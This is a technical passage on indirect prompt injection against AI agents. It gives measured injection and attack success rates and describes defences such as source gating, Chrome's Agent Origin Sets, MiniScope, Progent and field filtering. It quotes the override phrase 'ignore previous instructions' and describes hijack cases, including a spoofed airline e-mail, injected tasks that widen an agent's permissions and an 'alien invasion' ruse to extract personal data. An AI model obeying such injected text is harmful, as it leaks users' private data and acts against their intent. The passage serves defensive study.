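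Real injections aren't independent either. *AgentCanary* (2026), a test of agents in working software environments, points out that an attacker who poisons a shared page or document once can affect many later runs, and possibly many agents. If ten of the 200 e-mails are copies of the same spam, an agent that ignores one copy will probably ignore the rest. That makes a hijack in any one run less likely than the formula suggests. As long as *q* and *s* are right for each item, the true chance can't exceed *n* × *q* × *s*, however closely the items are related. But dependence also bunches hijacks together, so a company might go months without one and then have fifty in a morning after the same message reaches every employee.

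### When reading less stops helping

The flight-date example assumes injections are scattered at random through the mailbox. But an attacker who wants a particular kind of data can write an e-mail that appears to come from the airline. The narrow search finds this e-mail because it contains the airline's name.

Suppose this e-mail is among both the 200 messages and the 3, and everything else in the example stays the same. The agent that reads 200 messages is now hijacked about 23,893 times in a million runs, and the agent that reads 3 is hijacked about 20,039 times. Narrowing the search now prevents 16% of the hijacks, down from over 98%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the one message that both agents read.

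Published attacks already use this kind of imitation. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies documented injections by their properties, lists the one in the GitHub demonstration as on-topic. The attacker wrote it to look like a genuine issue that needed investigation.

Narrow reading also loses much of its value if a hijacked agent can then read more, as the one in the GitHub demonstration did. In the original example, the narrow search leaves 60 hijacks in a million runs. In those runs, the attacker can get anything in the mailbox if the agent still has a tool that opens any message, but only the contents of the 3 messages from the search if software outside the model limits the run to them.

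An agent that limits its own reading sees fewer strangers' messages in its ordinary work, so it is less likely to be hijacked by an attacker who isn't targeting that task. This restraint gives no protection after a hijack, but an enforced restriction still limits how much the attacker can take.

### How common injections are

The best available measurements of *q* come from the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million.

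That figure is a minimum because a search for known phrases misses disguised injections and most of those in other languages. The archive also leaves out much of the content behind logins, and a malicious site can show an injection to AI agents while showing the archive's crawler a harmless page.

Individual sites also differ widely from the average. The 9,676 pages came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample. In about 81% of cases, the site's operator had placed the injection. Visitors' comments and posts accounted for less than 2%, and most of the rest was material that other people had placed on a platform, such as job advertisements. Injections were generally rarer on the most popular sites, although popular job-listing and shopping sites still had raised rates. An agent that compares job advertisements may therefore encounter far more injections than one that reads banks'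 websites.

#### What the injections were for

Just 13 of the 15,387 injections were meant to extract data, and 9 of those asked only for the model's operating instructions. The total includes results that Khodayari and colleagues added from two services that scan internet-connected machines. The largest group was meant to disrupt AI systems, for instance by making them return random numbers. Thousands of others told AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, or were meant to expose bots by getting them to include a particular word in their reply.

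Google reached a similar conclusion from its own search of Common Crawl. It looked for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each passage, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and text meant to keep AI agents away. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google did not see significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. The 32% rise in malicious injections that McKerchar cited comes from this study. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because agents have become more capable and automation has made attacks cheaper.

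Attacks on real sites exist. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published evidence of them in the same week as Google.

#### E-mail and other private sources

These web figures are a poor guide to mailboxes, where an attacker can send an injection directly to a chosen recipient. TechInformed reports that the security company Proofpoint observed a phishing e-mail that looked like a Gmail password notice and had injected instructions hidden in its source. This shows that such e-mails exist, but one example isn't enough to estimate how common they are.

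The flight-date example uses a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is more than 100 times the measured minimum for web pages. No measurement supports that rate for e-mail. A company that runs its own mail system could search a sample of stored messages for known injection phrases and hidden text. This would also give a minimum, but one based on the mail its agent reads.

### How often agents obey

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal. This can serve as an estimate of *s* if the agent read the injection on every attempt. The rates vary widely, partly because tests differ in who wrote the injections, how many attempts the attacker had, and what defences were on.

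#### Injections copied from real web pages

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model ran once on each of four versions of every page. Closed-source models such as GPT followed the injected instruction in 0.6% of runs, and small open models did so in 4.2%.

Models obeyed the malicious instruction more often when software had reduced the page to plain text (3.9% of runs) than when they read the full HTML (1.1%), perhaps because the HTML shows that a passage is hidden from human readers. Full HTML also caused errors in 20.3% of runs, mostly because the pages were too long for some of the models, so part of the lower rate came from runs that didn't finish. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

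These models had no tools to misuse, so the experiment measured whether an instruction changed a summary. An agent that can send e-mail might be more cautious or less cautious than they were.

#### Injections written by competitors

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants wrote attacks against 13 specific models. They made more than 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

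The rules made attacks easier than in real life by letting participants see the agent's whole conversation, which an outside attacker usually can't. They also made success harder, because an attempt counted only if the agent both did something harmful and met conditions for concealing it. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the systems under attack included leading models with their defences in place.

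An attacker may be able to try more than once, so even a 0.5% success rate can leave an agent exposed. If each attempt is independent, 100 attempts at that rate have a 39% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, ten attempts have a 59% chance. Sending a hundred e-mails is easy, unless the attacker needs to avoid attention. Switching to a different model may not protect the agent, because attacks that had worked on the most resistant models succeeded on others between 44% and 81% of the time.

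#### Injections planted in long tasks

INFUSE is a benchmark that combines 40 computing tasks, such as fixing errors and deploying software, with 56 attack scenarios. Eleven of these involve stealing data, such as a private login key. Nguyen and colleagues planted the injections in files, file names, settings, terminal output and archives, and ran each combination of model, task and attack once. Across 19 models, the average attack success rate was 19.6% as judged by a language model, and 15.4% according to automatic checks of what had happened on the machine. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

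The average covers small and old models, such as Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it doesn't describe any one product. All the agents could run any command on a test machine, which gave them more freedom than a mail assistant with a few fixed tools. This may be one reason the rates are higher than in the competition.

The researchers tested defences on a set of cases in which 58.2% of attacks succeeded when the agent had no defence. Classifiers designed to detect unsafe chat messages lowered the rate only to about 44%. Adding security instructions to the agent's own prompt lowered it to 14.3%, but some models then completed fewer of their legitimate tasks. Because about one injection in seven still succeeded, an agent with these instructions also needs limits on what it can access.

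A model's general ability only weakly predicted how well it resisted hijacking. In INFUSE, models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were only slightly harder to hijack. In the competition, a model's family and training also mattered more for resistance than its capability.

#### Choosing a value for the estimate

A published attack success rate is only as reliable as the software used to measure it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) audited one benchmark for injection attacks, identified four types of defect in the testing software, and measured how far each could shift the reported success rate. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence also succeed more often than the fixed attacks that most tests use.

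Even so, the measured figures give a sense of scale. Suppose an agent reads 100 ordinary web pages per run, those pages contain 8 injections per million (the measured minimum), and the agent obeys 0.6% of them, as closed-source models did. It would be hijacked about 5 times in a million runs, and almost none of those hijacks would be attempts at theft. If each of those runs instead included an injection aimed at that agent, the competition's rates would produce between 5,000 and 85,000 hijacks.

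An agent that browses widely and holds little private data therefore faces little risk, at least for now, so limiting the pages it reads brings little benefit. An agent with access to a valuable mailbox is more likely to attract a tailored attack, and its owner gains more by restricting what it can reach.

### Where in a run the injection appears

The formula treats *s* as constant, which implies that an injection in the first item is as dangerous as one in the last. Rashidi (2026) tested this in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* by placing an injection in the result of one of the first five tool calls. Rashidi used 20 scenarios, each with a task that takes three calls, and ran each scenario once per position.

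With the model GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs at the first call, 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and none at the fourth or fifth. But many runs ended before the agent reached the injection. Separating those runs from the ones in which the agent saw the injection gives a different picture:

| Tool call with the injection | Runs that reached it, out of 20 | Hijacks | Hijacks as a share of runs that reached it |
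|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the decline comes from agents finishing early, which changes *n*, not *s*. The last column also falls, but each figure after the first call is based on seven runs or fewer, so the column can't show whether the model became more resistant during the run. Rashidi found no consistent trend in resistance. Claude Haiku 4.5 was not hijacked at any position, partly because it resisted the instruction and partly because it made few tool calls.

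These results support stopping an agent as soon as it has the answer, since an agent that stops after two calls can't read an injection in the third result. They are less useful for deciding which results to check. Rashidi suggests that checking only the first tool result would catch 67% of the successful attacks in the study, but an attacker who knew about that check would try to place the injection in a later result. The study is also inconsistent about whether a fixed limit on the number of turns helps. Its abstract describes the attack success rate as stable across limits of three, five and seven turns, while its summary of the experiments gives 10% for a limit of three and 65% for the other two.

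On longer tasks, INFUSE found that models that took more steps in ordinary runs tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within any one model, however, the correlation was about zero. The correlation across models may reflect other differences between them, and neither result isolates the effect of an injection's position. Until someone tests current models with enough runs at each position, a constant *s* is a reasonable assumption for a rough estimate.

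### Measuring a particular agent

An owner can measure *s* for their own agent, rather than rely on the published figure, by planting harmless test injections where the agent will read them. Several companies and open-source projects offer red-teaming services that generate such attacks automatically. When a service finds nothing, the agent may have resisted the attacks, or the attacks may have been weak or never have reached it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a benchmark for testing the services themselves.

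GreyZone contains 10 independently developed agent applications and 46 attack scenarios. In one scenario, the attacker sells goods through an online shop, can submit a product review, and tries to make a shopping agent e-mail them a customer's account and order details. Separate software checks the outgoing mail for real customer data, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's claim that it sent something or the testing service's claim that the attack succeeded. Zhou and colleagues have so far reported preliminary case studies of one service, Promptfoo, on two of the applications, which is too little evidence to rank the services.

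Owners can follow the same practice in their own tests. For each run, they should record whether the injection entered the agent's context and whether data reached the test recipient. Runs in which the agent never read the injection should not count as resistance, although they show how often the agent would avoid it in normal reading. Timeouts and crashes should be counted separately.

The number of runs also matters. When Rashidi recorded no hijacks in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the hijack rate still extended to 16.1%. If an agent reads 100 test injections and obeys none, its true rate could still be about 3%, which is higher than the 2% in the flight-date example.

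## Limiting which sources an agent can read for a task

An owner can reduce an agent's exposure by deciding, before each task starts, which sources the agent may use. At that point an attacker has normally had no chance to influence which sources seem relevant. Once the agent has read an untrusted page, that page may influence what the agent looks for next.

### Deriving the limit and enforcing it

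A gating function is a component that receives no untrusted content and selects the sources a task may use. It can be a language model, a set of fixed rules or a mixture of the two. It takes the user's request and a list of the available sources, and returns the ones the task needs. Separate software between the agent and its tools checks every call and refuses any that would use a source the gating function did not select.

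*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system called CapScope that works this way for coding agents. Before any text from the code repository or any tool output is available, the host program turns a prediction of what the task will need into a limit on the agent's permissions for the whole task. When the agent tries to read a file, change one or run a command, the host checks the call first and can block it and tell the model why. If the agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's permissions must stay within the same limit.

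Even the user's request may contain an attacker's words. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks for a summary of a customer's support message that contains an instruction to delete all e-mails. They trust the user's own instructions but not everything in the prompt. An interface can support this by keeping pasted text and attachments separate from what the user typed, and passing only the typed text to the gating function. In the RovoBlast attack, a link filled in the whole request, so without this separation a gating function would have derived its limit from the attacker's text.

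Telling the model which sources to use is not enough, because a hijacked model may not follow the instruction. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues, based on a year of running a browser agent, that code should enforce safety limits instead of leaving them to the model's judgement. He considers even a 1% vulnerability rate unacceptable for an agent with full access to someone's bank, e-mail and company systems. He founded a company that makes a browser agent, so he has an interest in the design he recommends, but the reasoning holds without his production experience.

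Software can enforce a limit on what an agent reads only if it can determine what data an action will access. Many browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks would apply equally to opening a recipe and opening a bank statement. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the HTTP messages the browser sends to websites, because those messages show which site and operation a click leads to.

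*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which an owner can set limits, including which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs a tool, and which arguments the agent may give it. Limits on arguments are important for reading because permission to use a tool that opens e-mails covers the entire mailbox unless another rule restricts the agent to certain senders, folders or searches.

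### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

The most detailed public design for limiting a browser agent's sources comes from Google. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that an agent often has to work across sites, for example to collect ingredients from a recipe and then fill a basket at an online shop. The same-origin policy would make that impossible if Chrome applied it to the agent unchanged. Chrome's design, called Agent Origin Sets, gives each session a list of permitted origins instead:

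1. **Proposing origins.** The planning model, which chooses the agent's next action, proposes the origins it wants to use. It reads web pages, so an injection could influence its proposals.
2. **Gating.** A gating function decides which of these origins are relevant to the user's task. It has no exposure to untrusted web content.
3. **Sorting.** Approved origins go into one of two sets. The agent can take in content from a read-only origin. On a read-writable origin, it can also click and type.
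4. **Withholding frames.** If a page embeds a frame from an origin outside the sets, Chrome leaves the frame out of what it sends to the model. The user still sees the advertisement, but the model doesn't.
5. **Checking new origins.** If the planning model wants to open a page on a new origin, another model checks that the origin is relevant before Chrome adds it and loads the page. Chrome makes the same check when a page redirects itself to a new origin.
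6. **Checking addresses.** If the planning model writes a web address itself, fixed code allows it only if it is a known, public address.

The model in the fifth step is a variant of what Google calls the User Alignment Critic. The critic receives a description of the agent's proposed action, but not the unfiltered text of the page, and approves or rejects the action. A rejection goes back to the planning model, which can try another plan or return control to the user.

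The sixth step closes the route that EchoLeak used, because an address with private text added to it is not a known public address. A small leak may still be possible if the attacker's site is among the permitted origins. An agent that opens one of 1,024 existing pages on that site reveals 10 bits of information to the attacker, about enough for a three-digit number.

#### What the design leaves open

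Information can still move between origins in the two sets. If a task lets the agent read the user's webmail and type on a shop's website, an injection could make it copy a private message to the shop's site. The sets limit where the message can go, so they protect the user most when few origins are writable.

An attacker may also influence the checks through a domain name, even if the checks never read a page. The critic has to know which origin the agent wants to open, and anyone can register a name that sounds relevant to booking a flight or tracking a parcel. Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the critic directly. For banking and medical sites, Chrome adds a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. It compares the address with a list of sensitive sites and asks the user before the agent opens one.

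#### The first version

Google's December 2025 post said that the first version tracked only the read-writable set. Parker's reason was that Google could not find the right balance without seeing how users' tasks ran into the limits. The post doesn't explain how this version treated pages that the agent only read. A few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the version of Chrome's agent they tested read an embedded page from another origin.

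The post gives neither an attack success rate nor a task success rate. Whenever engineers change the agent, Google's automated tests measure the attack success rate using malicious sites in a closed test environment. Without published results, the case for Agent Origin Sets depends on the logic of the design.

### Exposing only the tools a task needs

An older way to limit sources is to hide tools. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, includes a defence of this kind called the tool filter. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's task and lists the tools the task requires, and the software removes the rest. An agent without a file tool can't open the user's files, even if it tries to follow an injected instruction to do so.

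AgentDojo gives agents everyday tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and plants injections in the data that their tools return. It measures whether the attack reached its goal and whether the agent completed the user's task. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) ran the tool filter on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With the filter, the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded than with their own system, which also checks the arguments of each call. They attribute this to the filter keeping or removing whole tools. If it keeps a payment tool, an attacker can use the tool to pay himself, and if it removes the tool, the agent can't pay the user's bill. The same problem applies to reading, because such a filter gives the agent either the entire mailbox or none of it.

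These results are for a 2024 model facing fixed attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks with one of its standard attacks, using 20 pairs of task and injection for each condition. The attack failed against both models even without a defence. A strict list of permitted actions therefore could not lower the attack success rate, and it reduced task success without an attack from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a considerable attack success rate, and an attacker could write new injections for these models.

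#### Risk-aware capability gating

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes software that chooses which tools the model can see at each step. Each tool's entry records what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. The software looks for the best route from what the agent has so far to the user's goal, and shows the model only the next tools on that route. A tool that can change or send something stays hidden until a trusted step has established the approval it needs. For example, the tool for sending e-mail appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

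The software gives each route a score and takes the lowest:

**score = number of steps + *λ* × total risk**

A read-only tool has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible or outward-facing action 4. The owner sets *λ*, which determines how heavily the software weighs risk. Suppose one route uses a single tool with a risk of 4 and another uses four read-only tools. With *λ* = 2, the risky route scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and the safe one scores 4, so the software takes the safe one. With *λ* = 0.5, the risky route scores only 3. The software then picks it, finds that the tool lacks approval, and may have to stop. In Iyer and Babu's tests, a *λ* of 0.5 lowered task success from 100% to 89% for this reason.

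The test used a simulated set of 100 tools for e-mail, files and calendars. Seven models each faced 240 attacks, which combined 80 tasks with three phrasings of the injection. When the software chose tools by usefulness alone, the agents made the attacker's high-risk call in 25% of trials. When it also accounted for risk and approval, they never made that call. Under both methods, the agents completed every task that needed a high-risk tool.

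All seven models produced the same figures, so the results reflect the filter more than the models. The 25% is the 20 of 80 tasks in which the simpler filter exposed a risky tool too soon. The protection also depends on attackers being unable to forge an approval, and it failed when Iyer and Babu let injected text record one.

The method keeps file tools away from a task that needs only e-mail, but it does little to limit reading within a source. Read-only tools need no approval, so once an e-mail task calls for the tool that opens messages, the gating doesn't restrict which messages the agent opens.

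### Calculating permissions for each task

Two other systems, MiniScope and Progent, work out what a task is allowed to do and then check each tool call. MiniScope uses the permissions that online services already offer, and Progent writes new rules that can be much narrower than those permissions.

#### MiniScope

Many services use a standard called OAuth to let people connect an application to their account without sharing their password. The service divides its operations into permissions called scopes, such as one for reading mail and another for reading and deleting it. Under MiniScope, an agent starts with no scopes. It submits a plan listing the operations it wants to use, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers them. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any new scopes and checks every call against the approved ones.

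Zhu and colleagues define the smallest set as the one that minimises

**Σ cost(*v*) × *x*(*v*)**

where *x*(*v*) is 1 if the set includes scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. Every operation in the plan must fall under at least one included scope. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits.

The calculation is necessary because several scopes often permit the same operation, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations. Suppose a plan has to read an event and list the user's calendars. One scope permits reading events plus one other operation, another permits listing calendars plus one other, and a combined scope permits both plus one other. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation gives a total of 2 + 2 = 4 permitted operations, while the combined scope permits only 3. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't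 discuss whether there is always a single best set of scopes. Two sets could have the same total but expose different things.

The number of operations a scope permits is a poor measure of how much an agent can read. Google Calendar has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events the user owns. MiniScope treats them as equivalent because they permit the same operations, although the second may expose far more private information. Similarly, read-only access to Gmail covers every message in the account. MiniScope doesn't claim to stop an injection that makes the agent use an existing permission on a different item, such as another e-mail. An owner could replace the formula MiniScope uses to choose scopes with one that reflects how sensitive the data is, but MiniScope could still choose only from the scopes the service offers.

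Zhu and colleagues measured how small MiniScope's permissions were, how much delay it added and how often it interrupted users. They generated artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. MiniScope added 1–7% to running time. Commercial language models asked to pick the permissions instead scored 70–83% for choosing the smallest set, and open models scored 20–34%. These results support using ordinary software to choose permissions, but they don't measure how often attacks or tasks succeed.

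#### Progent

Progent's rules cover both the tool an agent calls and the arguments it passes. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. A language model reads the request and the list of tools, then writes a policy that permits only a search for Alice's address and the e-mail's subject line. The software blocks any call that no rule permits and prompts the agent to try another way. Because the rules are exact, the check gives the same result every time, even though a language model wrote the rules.

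On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that, without attacks, the agent completed 76.3% of tasks with Progent and 79.4% without it. Under attack, it completed 61.3% with Progent and 54.0% without it, presumably because fewer injections diverted it from the user's task. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

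For the AgentDojo runs, Shi and colleagues let the agent use all non-sensitive read-only tools in every task and relied on the generated rules to control the other tools. The fall in successful attacks therefore came mainly from blocking harmful actions, such as sending money or forwarding mail, and the results don't show what restricting reading further would achieve. An owner can write equally strict rules for reading, as the search for Alice's e-mail illustrates, but the share of tasks completed could then drop by more than three percentage points.

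Progent also checks only tool calls, so it would not have stopped a leak like EchoLeak, which went out through the assistant's answer.

### Short-lived logins and logged-out browsing

The systems above decide which calls an agent may make. An owner can also restrict the login the agent uses, so that the service itself rejects anything outside the task. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization*, a guide to an open-source authorisation system, describes agents that start with no permissions and receive only those each task requires. An agent might get permission to create a ticket in one project, whereas an ordinary login would let it do so in every project. The owner can limit the permission to a single session or a particular agent, and set an expiry time.

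Expiring permissions limits how long an agent keeps access it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and keeping privileges minimal over the whole life of a login. An agent may have had a good reason to read a folder on Monday, but if its login still has access on Thursday, an attacker could use it. MiniScope discards a session's permissions when the session ends, unless the user chose "Always allow". It also keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent, adding them to a call only after the call passes the check, so an injection can't make the agent reveal them.

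An agent with five minutes of access to a mailbox can read many messages, so the owner has to limit both how long a login lasts and which data it can reach. Many services offer fine control only over how long it lasts.

In logged-out browsing, the agent uses a browser profile with no saved sessions, so every site treats it as a visitor who hasn't signed in. It can still read the news, compare prices or look up a timetable, but if a hijacked agent opens the user's bank site, it sees only the sign-in page. Meta's hypothetical research assistant works this way. AgentDojo's attack and task success rates don't apply to this measure because its agents call tools and don't browse with a person's saved sessions.

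Logging out reduces the private data an agent can reach, but the agent still reads whatever attackers publish and is just as likely to obey it. Private details can also enter the context from the user's request, earlier conversation or the agent's memory. On a company network, some internal pages may open without a login, so the logged-out browser should also run outside that network. Logging out barely limits research on public pages, but it rules out any task that involves the user's accounts.

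In Chrome's design, the agent must get the user's confirmation before Chrome signs in to a site with a saved password, and the model never sees the password. The user can then let the agent sign in to one account for a task and stay signed out of the others.

### When a request does not say what data it needs

All these methods depend on identifying which data a task requires, but requests in ordinary language rarely specify this. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, call this the semantic boundary problem. Answering "Am I free for dinner with Sam on Friday?" clearly requires Friday's calendar. It may also require Sam's last message, if that message proposed a time, or the user's train booking, if the user will be out of town. Someone who knows the user well could guess which data is needed, but a gating function that receives only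 the question has little information to base the decision on.

The gating function can permit too little, so that the agent fails or gives a wrong answer, such as saying that Friday is free when a booking shows otherwise. It can also let the agent read more than the task needs, which may go unnoticed. Failed tasks produce complaints, so an owner who adjusts the function in response to complaints will tend to loosen it over time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly refused calls and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented, and notes that researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate such limits.

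Some tasks can't be planned from the request. When the agent opens Alice's to-do list, it finds a request to summarize the user's recent e-mails and post the summary to Slack. The agent now needs two more sources and an outbound channel, and it learned this from a message that someone else wrote.

The flight-date task falls between these cases. The gating function can allow a mail search for the airline's name and block web access, file access and the tool for sending mail, while the mail tool opens only the messages that the search returned. If the user didn't name the airline, the agent can search for booking confirmations or ask which airline it was. Asking keeps its reading narrower.

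### Widening access during a task

If the first limit is too tight, the system can request more access from the user or the gating function, or it can stop. An attacker can exploit either kind of request, because text the agent reads can prompt unnecessary requests as easily as necessary ones.

#### Asking the user

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks an agent to reply to an e-mail about next week's event. The user approves read-only access to Gmail. The e-mail invites the user to a film night, but also contains instructions to delete the message after replying and to include this step in the plan. The agent makes a new plan to reply and delete the e-mail, and MiniScope prompts the user to approve full access to Gmail.

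In the example, the user refuses and the task ends, which stops the attack but also means that the reply the user wanted is not sent. A less careful user could easily have agreed, because sending a reply did require a new permission, the user had reason to expect a prompt, and the attacker only had to expand the legitimate request slightly. If the prompt listed sending and deleting separately, the user could approve sending and refuse deleting, provided the service has a scope for sending alone.

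Frequent permission prompts make careless approval more likely. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the type of user. Users can allow a scope once, for the session or permanently, and the longer options reduce interruptions but leave more access in place. Within a session, MiniScope keeps earlier permissions when it calculates new ones. An agent can therefore gain access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out through separate approvals, none of which looks dangerous by itself. Each prompt should show all the access the agent would have after approval, as well as the new access it is requesting.

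#### Asking the gating function

A gating function can decide whether an agent may read a new source without interrupting anyone. Chrome uses this method when its agent requests access to a new origin. The main risk is that the planning model making the request has already read untrusted pages. Showing the gating function less of that model's reasoning makes it harder for an attacker to manipulate, but also gives it less information about why the agent needs the source. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may request broader permissions than the user intended.

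In Progent, after a tool call, a language model first decides whether the policy might need changing, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. A solver, software that can prove statements about exact rules, then checks whether the new policy permits any call that the old one refused. If it does, the change is an expansion and needs approval; otherwise it is a narrowing and takes effect at once.

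In the example of Alice's list, adding the mail and Slack tools is an expansion. Limiting Slack messages to the user's account, after the agent has looked up the account's name, is a narrowing. If a recent e-mail contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger and the model adds the tool for sending mail, the solver reports another expansion. The solver will detect every attempt to add access, but it can't distinguish Alice's request from the attacker's, so someone or something else has to make that judgement.

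Shi and colleagues compared four ways of handling the changes on AgentDojo:

| Setting | How the policy can change | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed policy** | The first policy stays in force throughout | 2.5% |
| **Refuse expansions** | Narrowings take effect; expansions never do | Below 1.0% |
| **Accept expansions** | All changes take effect | 1.0% |
| **Human review** | A person checks the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

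The fixed policy did worse than accepting every change, probably because it could never become stricter as the agent learned details such as the right recipient. The agent also completed fewer tasks under the fixed policy. The result for human review is a best case because it assumes a security-conscious person who would never permit payments without restricting the recipient.

Shi and colleagues also tested injections aimed at the update step. One added a reminder to update the policy and permit the necessary tools. These injections raised the attack success rate only slightly, even when every proposed expansion of the policy was accepted. The protection in that setting came from the language model not proposing the attacker's change, and a better injection might get it to do so.

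Only 6% of policy changes in these tests were expansions, which suggests that approvals need not be a burden. But the agents could already use the ordinary read-only tools without asking, so an owner who limits reading as strictly as sending should expect more requests.

#### Stopping

The agent can instead end the task, report what it found and say what else it would need. The user then makes a new request, and the gating function sets a new limit in a fresh context. That context contains no injected text unless the user or the agent's memory carries some over. Christodorescu and colleagues consider resetting the context secure but note that the agent loses what it had learned. Recovering that information takes a few seconds for a question about a flight, but may mean repeating most of the work for a long research task.

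An owner can choose among these responses based on what the new source would add. A gating function can reasonably allow another public website in a session that contains no private data. If the task needs one more private source, such as a particular folder, the user can decide on a request that names it. If the new access would complete the lethal trifecta, stopping is safer, because the agent may be making the request in response to an injected instruction it has already read.

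## Filtering data within a source before the model sees it

A source that an agent is allowed to use usually holds more than the task needs. Access to a customer database may cover every field of every record, and access to a web page covers its comments and advertisements as well as the paragraph the user wants. A filter between the tool and the model can remove part of what the tool returns.

Removing private data from a source limits what a hijacked agent can leak, and removing text that strangers wrote makes a hijack less likely. A filter that is effective against one of these risks may do little to reduce the other.

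### Fetching only the fields a task needs

The simplest filter is a fixed query that returns named fields. Suppose an employee of an online shop asks an agent where a customer's parcel is going and when it will arrive. The shop's customer record has twenty fields, and its general-purpose tool returns all of them. The developer can add a delivery tool that always runs the same query:

```
SELECT parcel_status, delivery_date, delivery_address
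FROM customers
WHERE customer_number = ?
```

The question mark stands for the customer's number. Software should take that number from the employee's request and prevent the agent from changing it. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the agent look up other customers one by one.

| Fields in the record | Number | Text an outsider typed | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel status, delivery date | 2 | No | Yes |
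| Delivery address | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Name, e-mail address, phone number, billing address, security question | 5 | Yes | No |
| Customer number, date of birth, card number, card expiry date | 4 | No | No |
| Order contents, purchase history, returns history, loyalty status, marketing preferences | 5 | No | No |
| Customer's messages, complaints, staff notes | 3 | Yes, including passages that staff copied | No |

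The query keeps private card details out of the context, along with the untrusted text in messages and complaints, where an attacker would have the most room to write. A date can't contain an instruction if the database accepts only dates, and neither can a status that the shop's software picks from a short list. The address is still a risk because a customer can type a sentence into its second line. The developer can limit the address's length or check it against a postal register.

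The developer chose the three fields before any customer's text arrived, so nothing in that text can change the choice. This protection is lost if the model writes the query. The query language GraphQL, for example, lets a program retrieve only the fields listed in its query, but a hijacked agent could list all twenty. The list has to come from the developer or from a gating function at the start of the task.

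Many tools return far more than this. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to e-mail a payment date and amount to an auditor. The file tool returned the whole transaction record, and the agent sent the card number and security code too. In tests in an environment built from 6,675 real tools, the agent sent sensitive data that the task didn't require in 57% of the possible chains of tool calls, and 65% of all the fields it sent were unnecessary. A panel of language models classified the fields as necessary or unnecessary, and its labels closely matched a manual check of a sample. The tests involved no attacker. They also counted only what agents sent, so the share of unnecessary fields among those the agents read was probably higher.

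Lin and colleagues recommend splitting broad tools into single-purpose ones, like the delivery tool above. This works for records with known fields and for recurring questions. It is harder for a general assistant, whose developer can't foresee every request, and for e-mails and web pages, whose main text has no fields to select. For these, designers usually have a model choose what to keep.

### Filters that reduce private data

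#### AirGapAgent

In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) studied an assistant that answers an outsider's questions on the user's behalf, for example while booking a restaurant table. The restaurant has good reason to ask for a phone number but not for a medical history. In an attack they call context hijacking, the outsider invents a situation in which sharing the data would seem acceptable. One message claimed that aliens had invaded and would attack Earth unless the assistant revealed everything, including the user's age.

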